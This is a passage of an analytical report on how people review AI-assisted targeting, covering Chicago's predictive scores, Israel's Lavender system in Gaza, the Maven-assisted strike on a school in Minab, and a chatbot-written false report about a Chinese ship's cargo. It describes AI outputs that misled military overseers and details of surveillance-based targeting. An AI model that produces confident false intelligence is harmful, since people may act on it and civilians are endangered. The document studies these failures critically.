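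Police who used the scores often misunderstood them. One district commander told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates. In the police department's data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed gang members. The scores appeared in arrest reports, and KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used them to choose people for targeted busts.

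When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the Chicago police announced that they were already using the fifth. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The inspector general's office reviewed versions five and six and judged the scores unreliable. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal funding ended. Exposing the programme's mistakes took years, even with the help of court records and a public inspector.

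### Are human analysts any better?

A common reply is that human analysts have biases too. An officer may distrust a neighbourhood where his friend died, and nobody has a record of his error rates. Software gives the same score for the same data, so testers can run it on thousands of past cases, compare its errors for men and women, and correct it. Bruun and Bo accept that bias in military decisions is much older than AI. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended checking whether the officers' other methods of identifying people at risk could predict accurately.

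Critics answer that software can spread a bias further, because a fault in a scoring model affects every person it scores, while an analyst's prejudice affects only the cases she handles. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. Bode objects to contrasting AI with human judgement at all, because people choose the data and the labels and then decide how to use the results. She also points out that systems which later proved biased had worked acceptably in testing. Being able to measure software's errors is an advantage only if somebody measures them, on the right population and with correct labels.

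Evidence on predictive policing software is mixed. Saunders and colleagues describe a field trial in which software identified small areas at high risk of crime better than crime analysts did, and patrols in the areas it chose reduced crime. Some of the researchers who ran the trial had developed the software. Another trial found that predictive software did not reduce property crime compared with the usual maps of crime hot spots. Both trials tested predictions about places, which is a different task from judging a person's allegiance.

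A fair test for targeting would use people from a place and period outside the software's training data. One group of analysts would judge them from the raw records, the software would score them, and a second group of analysts would judge them with the software's help. Each method would have to name the same number of people, because a shorter list is usually more precise. Investigators who didn't know which method had chosen whom would then establish what each person really was and compare the errors by sex, age and district.

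Checking everybody would take too long, but the investigators could check all the names on the three lists and a random sample of everyone else. They would also need to look beyond the army's files, because if the analysts and the software both learned from the same mislabelled records, they could make the same mistake about the clerk.

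## How did Israeli officers use Lavender's scores in Gaza?

The most detailed public account of people working from target scores concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that rates individuals. *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reports what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about using AI to choose people to kill. All six served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. A senior officer he calls B. gave many of the details about how officers checked names.

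### From dozens of targets to thousands

The officers said that in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, the army used the term "human target" only for senior militants, and its rules allowed it to kill them at home even with civilians present. Before each attack, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's role and find out where he lived and when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this by hand for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. According to B., the army didn't know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

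The Israeli army used Lavender to find suspected militants. Officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham said that it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Washington Post, which published its own investigation in December 2024, reported that traits that could raise a score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and being named in Hamas files. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B., one of the officers he interviewed, said this was the peak, since the number rose and fell as the army changed the score needed to mark someone.

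Officers used Lavender alongside other systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helped them build files on fixed targets such as buildings, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute. The Washington Post describes the Gospel more broadly, as a system that combined estimates from many algorithms and that analysts could query. Aviv Kohavi, a former army chief of staff, said the Gospel produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced 50 a year.

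Officers put the names of people Lavender had marked into a tracking program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when one of those people entered his family home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for somebody at his level to make.

### The sample check

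About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Until then Lavender had been an auxiliary tool, but the army now authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. Abraham's sources said that if Lavender classified a man as a militant, officers were to treat that more or less as an order, and did not have to ask why or look at the raw intelligence.

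The 90 per cent is an estimate of precision, because the staff sampled people whom the system had already selected. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. Chance alone would not have distorted the 90 per cent figure much, since with 300 people in the sample the margin of error would be between three and four percentage points.

A better reason to doubt the figure is that affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he didn't consider militants. Checkers who shared the team's loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified.

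The threshold also kept changing. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted at them to bring more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold usually means that a larger share of the people flagged are misidentified, so 3,700 mistakes may be an underestimate.

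The officers also said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The army would then bomb that man in his house with his family.

### Twenty seconds

The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only human check on identity was whether the person was male. The army believed that the armed groups' military wings contained no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B., one of the officers, could tell a person's sex from their voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

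This check could reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother, however carefully B. listened. B. said that phones passed between men caused most of the mistakes.

The Washington Post reported that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. The table shows how much time longer reviews would have taken if 100 of those soldiers had been on duty at any moment and had done nothing but review Lavender's list.

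| Time per person | Work for 37,000 people | Time needed by 100 reviewers around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 19 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 11 weeks |

The army was large enough to spend half an hour on each name, but this would have occupied the whole centre for eight days while the Gospel's recommendations accumulated. Spending five hours on each name would have been impossible at the pace commanders wanted. The speed of review therefore depended partly on how many people the army decided to put on the list.

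Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but officers did not necessarily review them all, since a marked person could stay on the list for weeks without an officer choosing him for attack. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage, so the 20-second voice check was not the only human work that went into a strike. At 20 seconds each, he could have checked 60 people in 20 minutes. If he had spent half an hour on each person, he would have finished 16 in an eight-hour shift instead of dozens.

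It is also unclear how long the army bombed junior militants en masse. An officer called E. said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the wholesale approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came after about two weeks, and another source said it took a few more weeks before the tracking systems included everyone Lavender had marked. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates.

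### The checks after approval

The officers said that the army had automated or dropped several later steps that might have caught some of the errors. Software estimated how many civilians were in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house of ten. One source said that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

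A soldier described a similar method to The Washington Post. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mobile mast and dividing that number by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The soldier objected that the formula left out children without phones and phones that were switched off.

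Hours could pass between an alert from Where's Daddy? and the strike. In one case, a source said, officers understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were inside. After strikes on junior militants, the army also stopped investigating whom it had killed, so it lost one of its few chances to find out whether Lavender's error rate was still 10 per cent.

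### The army's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the military's reply in full. The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians case by case.

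The denial about prediction is the hardest part to accept. Abraham obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that learned from lists of known militants and rated other Palestinians by their resemblance to them. He said officers then ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham presents this system as one like Lavender, so the two may not be the same, but three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group.

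The army's claim about independent examination is harder to judge, because its statement describes directives and most of the officers' testimony describes practice. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored a directive under pressure. But Abraham's sources also said that the army itself had waived the requirement for junior suspects, which directly contradicts the statement. The orders in force in October 2023 would resolve the contradiction, but neither the army's reply nor Abraham's article includes them.

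### What later reporting added

The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and their accounts differ more than those of Abraham's officers. Two of them said that officers had previously needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. This person thought cutting the work in half was acceptable in a war, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

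The army replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. B. also signed off on his targets, so a signature alone doesn't show how much the officer checked.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, an experimental study of American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, and think that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They cite The Washington Post's investigation, which gives a range of three minutes to five hours. That range counts against the idea that every review took seconds, but the same article reports checks of only the target's sex and attacks without any corroboration, so it supports only half of their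 correction. Together, the two investigations establish at most that some reviews were extremely short at certain times, and neither gives what share of all reviews these were.

B.'s account differs less from that of Kahn and colleagues than the footnote suggests. B. said that he needed only 20 seconds because his superiors had asked him to check nothing except the person's sex. He did not say that the software limited him to that time. In both accounts, commanders had decided how much certainty was enough.

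The Washington Post's sources make Abraham's account more credible, but the two investigations may not be fully independent. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so most sources stay anonymous, and outsiders can't tell whether some of them spoke to both publications. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), a commentary from a British defence institute, concluded that nobody could fully assess the claims unless the army opened its systems to inspection. It still judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

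Disclosures in 2025 concerned the scale of the army's computing and its count of the dead. In February, an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) and based on internal company information found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the attack of 7 October. This figure does not show how long anyone spent on a score.

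In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported figures from an internal intelligence database that the magazine obtained with Local Call and the Guardian. The database named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 dead. The 83 per cent figure assumes that everyone else who died was a civilian. Intelligence sources said the true number of militants killed was probably higher, because the database left out fighters nobody had identified by name. The army confirmed that the database existed and at first did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later called them incorrect.

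Nobody can calculate Lavender's error rate from these deaths, because the figures don't separate people whom Lavender had marked from bystanders or people killed in other ways. The list of 47,653 names, about 2 per cent of Gaza's population, does allow a rough check on the 90 per cent figure. For 90 per cent of 37,000 marks to be right, Lavender would have had to mark 33,300 of the people on the list and only about one in 600 of everyone else. If it had wrongly marked one in 100, about 22,500 of the 37,000 marks would have been mistakes. An accuracy of 90 per cent is possible but would require a very good classifier, and this check also relies on the army's definition of a militant.

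### Why was approval so quick?

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American policy institute, separates two effects of decision-support systems. They can affect how people respond to recommendations, and they can help an army find and attack more lawful targets, faster. This matters for Gaza because a reviewer may approve targets quickly without trusting the software too much. The testimony contains some evidence for three explanations: automation bias in individual reviewers, orders that permitted quick approval, and a high tolerance for civilian deaths.

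Some of B.'s remarks fit automation bias. He said officers had checked more at first and stopped once they saw Lavender was usually right. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the officers knew about the 10 per cent error rate. One said the protocol was to go ahead even without being sure the machine was right, because "statistically it's fine". Officers who knew the error rate and accepted it had not necessarily misjudged the machine.

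The case for automation bias is weaker still for the most senior officers. According to The Washington Post, the reports they received didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a recommendation can't be deferring to the software, though he may well be trusting the report too much. Research doesn't always find over-trust. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) noted that one study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them.

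Orders explain more of the testimony. The officers described a formal authorisation, a protocol that reduced the check to confirming the target's sex, and superiors who demanded more names. The Washington Post's account of the corroboration rule also describes a change of policy. A reviewer who follows such instructions may approve a target in 20 seconds whether or not he trusts the software. Still, officers who took part in killing civilians have a reason to emphasise their orders, and the army has a reason to emphasise directives that its officers may have broken.

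Tolerance for civilian deaths would explain why commanders gave such orders. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when in the past it had permitted none. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and 10 of the targets were the wrong men, it would kill 90 militants and 1,010 other people. Perfect checking would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes, but the other 90 would still kill 900 civilians. A commander who has already accepted those 900 deaths may see little point in slowing the campaign to prevent the other 110.

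Yet the army sometimes identified targets carefully even when it tolerated many civilian deaths. On several occasions it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander, and it still investigated afterwards whether he was dead. An officer who defended the use of Lavender thought that verifying a senior target was worth an intelligence officer's time, but that for a junior one the army should accept the risk of attacking by mistake. So how carefully officers checked targets seems to have depended on how much the army valued killing the right man, as well as on how many other people it was prepared to kill.

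The testimony most directly supports the explanation that officers relied on Lavender's scores because they were ordered to, and tolerance for civilian deaths is a likely reason for those orders. It can't isolate the effect of either, because within a few weeks the army widened the definition of a target, relaxed the checks, allowed more civilian deaths and pressed for more names, and the same officers worked under all of these changes. Automation bias may also have affected the orders, if commanders read too much into one sample of several hundred people. In that case, the misplaced trust was the commanders', and the reviewers were carrying out their orders.

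Records of individual reviews could help to separate the explanations. B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five and later rose again. If reviewers slowed down when the limit fell, while the rule for checking identity stayed the same, tolerance for civilian deaths probably affected their care. To show automation bias, investigators would need cases in which the orders required a full check, the file contained signs that the man was a civilian, and the reviewer had time to read it but still approved him as a target.

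## What did the war with Iran show about human review of AI-assisted targets?

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from officers who worked with it. For the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the best evidence comes from American officials who investigated a missile strike on a primary school and later spoke to reporters anonymously. They described how the school got onto a list of target sites that was produced with the help of software called the Maven Smart System.

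### What Maven does

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the software combines more than 150 data inputs and that commanders use it both to choose targets and to direct operations. Maven is used after intelligence is gathered and before the later reviews. Staff enter potential targets with what the military's databases record about them, and Maven produces a list of recommended targets. Preparing such a list, which includes judging how well each target fits the operation's aims, took hours in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of the work into several minutes.

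The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Washington Post report from March that Maven, with AI built in, was generating and prioritising targets for the campaign. The AI was reportedly Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A language model can summarise intelligence reports or pull locations out of them, but it isn't publicly known how much of the ranking Claude did. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American side of the war. He said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information and that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

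Lavender's score estimated whether a person belonged to an armed group, whereas a site's rank on a target list can depend on how much its destruction would help the operation. Ranking sites this way takes for granted that each one is what the database calls it. Suppose planners value a naval headquarters at 90 points and a fuel depot at 60. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the headquarters has moved out, attacking the site is worth only 54 points on average, even before counting the harm to anyone who has moved in, and the depot should come first. A ranking that ignores the doubt puts the headquarters first, even if its record is ten years old. Whether Maven's ranking took account of the age of a record is not public.

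Software like this also reduces the number of people who handle a list. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by CSET in 2024, is the source of an often repeated comparison: the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison is about an army corps before the war with Iran, so it doesn't show how many people worked on Centcom's list. Equal output also doesn't mean an equal number of mistakes. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets equally, each would have less than ten minutes per target in an eight-hour shift. With 2,000 people there would be two for every target, though many of them would be doing work that software can do well.

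### The strike on Minab

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and grounds of the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Early reports differed on the timing. A munitions consultant told Reuters that strikes hit the school and the base beside it at the same time or nearly so, while a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart.

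The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. That database still listed an IRGC facility, so the error came from an out-of-date record and not from a pattern that software had learned wrongly.

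NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the same walls and playground as the commercial image from the year before. The imagery may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the officials may have looked at the school without recognising it. If they could not tell a school from a barracks, newer imagery would not have helped.

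Nobody outside Iran has published an independent count of the dead, and the US government has not confirmed any figure. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters) gave the Iranian ambassador's figure in the first week. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure, and Straight Arrow News gives figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International.

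| Who gives the figure | Number killed |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 students |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156, including 120 students |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

The prosecutor gave the most detailed count, of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty gives the same total, so its count may not be independent. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any number, and doubted that dozens of boys would have been in a girls' school. She also said the pupils were children of IRGC naval personnel and accused Iran of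 using them as shields, but even if she is right, that would not make the school a military target.

### Did Maven nominate the school?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that the site of the Minab school was entered into Maven with other potential targets, still classified as an IRGC facility, and was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. If so, the error was already in the database before Maven processed it, and the school's own site was a listed target, so the damage to the school was not just collateral damage from an attack on its neighbour.

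It is much less clear how the site got from the input to the recommendations. The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so the software may have ranked anything with that label near the top. Or a planner may have wanted the site as a target from the start and used Maven mainly to keep the files together. Maven nominated the school only if the site was recommended because of Maven's ranking, and no official has said publicly that it was.

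| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The site had been a school for years | Satellite images and archived copies of the school's website |
| American missiles hit it | Anonymous Pentagon officials and UN investigators; the US government has not accepted responsibility |
| The main database still listed a military site | Anonymous officials |
| The site passed through Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry |
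| Maven's ranking put it on the first day's list | Not established |
| Claude handled the record | Not established |
| Software chose to attack the school without human approval | Nothing in the published reporting supports this |

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim plausibly describes the contract, since two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. But they added that people who use such tools often come to expect things of them that are not in the contract.

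It's hard to say whether the school would have survived if staff had drawn up the target list by hand. They would have started from the same wrong record. With hours instead of minutes, somebody might have ordered a new image or found the analyst's note, but the White House had demanded an overwhelming first strike, which would have put staff working by hand under pressure too.

### Who was supposed to notice?

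Two published accounts attribute the missing check to different faults. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials couldn't explain why the staff expected this.

CNN reported in July, according to Straight Arrow News, that some of the military's records on Iranian targets carried warnings that they were outdated and needed review. The military kept its target records in an old database, MIDB, and a newer AI-powered one, MARS, which is meant to eventually replace it. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them said that the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. It isn't entirely clear from this account whether the school's own record carried a warning.

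Both accounts could be true. The flags may have been in the databases without reaching the people who worked in Maven, or junior staff may have waited for a warning while their commanders saw one and went ahead. A better warning would have helped the staff but done little for commanders who had already seen one and decided that they couldn't spare the time.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have noticed the school, since their work includes mapping where civilians live and checking whether they are present. Just Security traces this work to a 2018 law, in which Congress required a policy on civilian harm, and to an action plan that the Pentagon released in 2022 after press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. About 200 people once did this work, but the Pentagon cut about 90 per cent of them under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Centcom's team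 went from ten people to one, although Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts.

No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews had become routine without being required. Officials blamed the lack of a review on the cuts and on a decision to leave the team out of the planning, but they weren't sure a review would have raised doubts about the site. One person could hardly have examined 1,000 targets, and even a team of ten would have had 100 each.

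The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) examined these cuts in a report dated 13 May, which assessed how well the Pentagon had carried out the 2022 plan. The report did not investigate the Minab strike. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), it found that the Pentagon had made progress until 2025 and had then in effect begun shutting down parts of the plan. The newspaper adds that this may violate federal law. This shift began after the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes in February 2025.

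The inspector general also found that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) noted that on the day the inspector general's report came out, the top commander overseeing the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The military could have used the database for that. Without such records, an army has little chance of learning what share of its 1,000 targets were mistakes. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash".

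### What officials have found so far

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. In the first week of March, Stewart and Ali reported that military investigators thought it likely that the United States was responsible but had not finished their work. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

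In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In its view, American forces had not made every check they could before treating the school as a military target, and this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. The mission's finding doesn't depend on whether a person or a program put the site on the list.

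Officials say the Pentagon's report on the school strike has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until at least after the congressional elections on 3 November. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the investigation unfinished.

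The elections passed without a published explanation of the strike. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed and put the dead at more than 170. It also reported that the Pentagon had refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit the base in Qatar where Centcom has a headquarters. The conclusion that "over-reliance" on AI contributed to the strike therefore rests on anonymous officials' descriptions of a report that has not been made public.

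### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions check for anything that would disqualify the target and for mistakes "that human review may have missed", and that they had already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had believed Maven was already doing roughly this before the strike.

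The source gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how well the new check works. It would need to find most of the bad records without flagging so many good ones that staff ignore it. It would also need to search beyond the main database, or it would miss a note in an unconnected system, as the people who approved the Minab strike did.

A useful software check can still make the result worse if people do less checking themselves. Suppose 20 records in a list of 1,000 are dangerously out of date, and careful reviewers working by hand would find 16 of them. The new function finds 15. If the reviewers now look only at the records it flags, five out-of-date records get through instead of four. If they still check every record as carefully as before, and the ones the software misses are no harder to spot than the rest, they should find four of those five.

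### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a case in which people did catch the mistake. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii was looking into the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the sequence:

1. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about the intelligence, which included information on the ship's manifest (its list of cargo).
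2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.
4. Military officials treated it like any other report and began preparing to intercept the ship.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards an interception. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely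 false" and "almost started a war".

CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It's also unclear why the officials looked again. If they always check the sources before a boarding, the safeguards worked, though very late. If somebody happened to be curious, the next false report may get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them.

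The officials who stopped the boarding had some advantages over those who approved the target list for Iran. They were dealing with one ship, and they had a strong reason to check the report carefully because a mistake would have meant a confrontation with China. The Minab site was one of more than 1,000 targets, and it looked like an ordinary military building to anyone who believed the database.

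### Was either case automation bias?

The officials' account of Minab comes close to describing automation bias. If Maven had no function for spotting stale records, any reliance on it to spot them was excessive, and failing to check because no warning appeared would be an error of omission. But the officials have described what some staff expected without showing that the expectation changed what anyone did. The staff might have skipped the check anyway because they had no time.

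To settle this, investigators would need to know who was responsible for checking the site, how much time that person had, and whether he or she could see the date of the imagery and order a newer picture. They could then look at how Centcom staff handled old records before they had Maven. If reviewers with the same amount of time per target used to catch more outdated records, the software probably made people less careful. If they caught just as few, time pressure is a better explanation. And if commanders saw a warning on the school's record and overrode it, as CNN's sources suggest may have happened, they relied too little on the automated system at that point.

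The analyst in the ship case made an error of commission by passing on the chatbot's wrong answer. Whether it was also automation bias depends on how reliable the chatbot had been on similar questions, whether the analyst could read the manifest directly, and how urgent the request was. Even a good record on routine questions would be a weak reason to believe a claim about something so rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and the chatbot always flags that ship but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would then flag about ten ships wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. An analyst who knew only that the chatbot was right 99.9 per cent of the time could easily have trusted it far too much.

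The commanders who prepared the boarding, by contrast, had a report in the usual format from an analyst in their own armed forces, and by CNN's account nobody noticed until the last moment that AI had produced it. They may have trusted the report too readily, but calling that automation bias would require evidence that they knew it came from a chatbot.

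## Why do people defer to automated advice, and when do they resist it?

A reviewer may approve quickly because of misplaced trust, time pressure or orders, which makes the cases from Gaza and Iran hard to interpret. Psychologists have studied reliance on machines in settings where they could control the time, the instructions and the accuracy of the advice, and knew which advice was wrong. They have proposed at least six reasons why people defer.

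| Explanation | What happens to the reviewer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Checking takes work, so she adopts the score as her answer | She checks least when checking takes most work, but uses contrary evidence that is already in front of her |
| Divided attention | Other tasks compete with checking the machine | She defers less when reviewing is her only task |
| Belief that machines are superior | She sees contrary evidence and assumes the machine knows better | She follows a machine more readily than a colleague who gives the same advice |
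| Rare errors | A long run of correct advice teaches her that checking finds nothing | She catches fewer errors the longer the run lasts |
| Time pressure | She has no time to form her own view | She defers less when she gets more time |
| Sharing blame | If she follows wrong advice, the system takes some of the blame; if she wrongly overrides it, she takes all of it | She defers less when she has to justify every approval herself |

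Several of these reasons for deferring can affect the same person. B., the officer who approved each of Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds, described working with a system that was usually right, distrusting the judgement of grieving soldiers, and having superiors who were in a hurry.

### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

A reviewer who spends half an hour on each recommendation can expect to see a mistake every five hours if one in ten is wrong. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 100, she can expect to see one every 50 hours, and she gets much more practice at approving recommendations between mistakes. The remaining mistakes are probably also more convincing. Engineers tend to fix obvious errors first, such as a tractor marked as a rocket launcher, which leaves cases like the phone repairman, whose records resemble a fighter's.

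A less careful reviewer with a better system can still let fewer mistakes through. Suppose the old system got 100 out of 1,000 recommendations wrong and the reviewer caught 80 of them, so 20 got through. The new system gets ten wrong and she catches only three, so seven get through. But if the army responds to the improvement by asking for 10,000 recommendations, 70 mistakes get through at the same rates, more than three times as many as with the old system.

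### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with the same design and results. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

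Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

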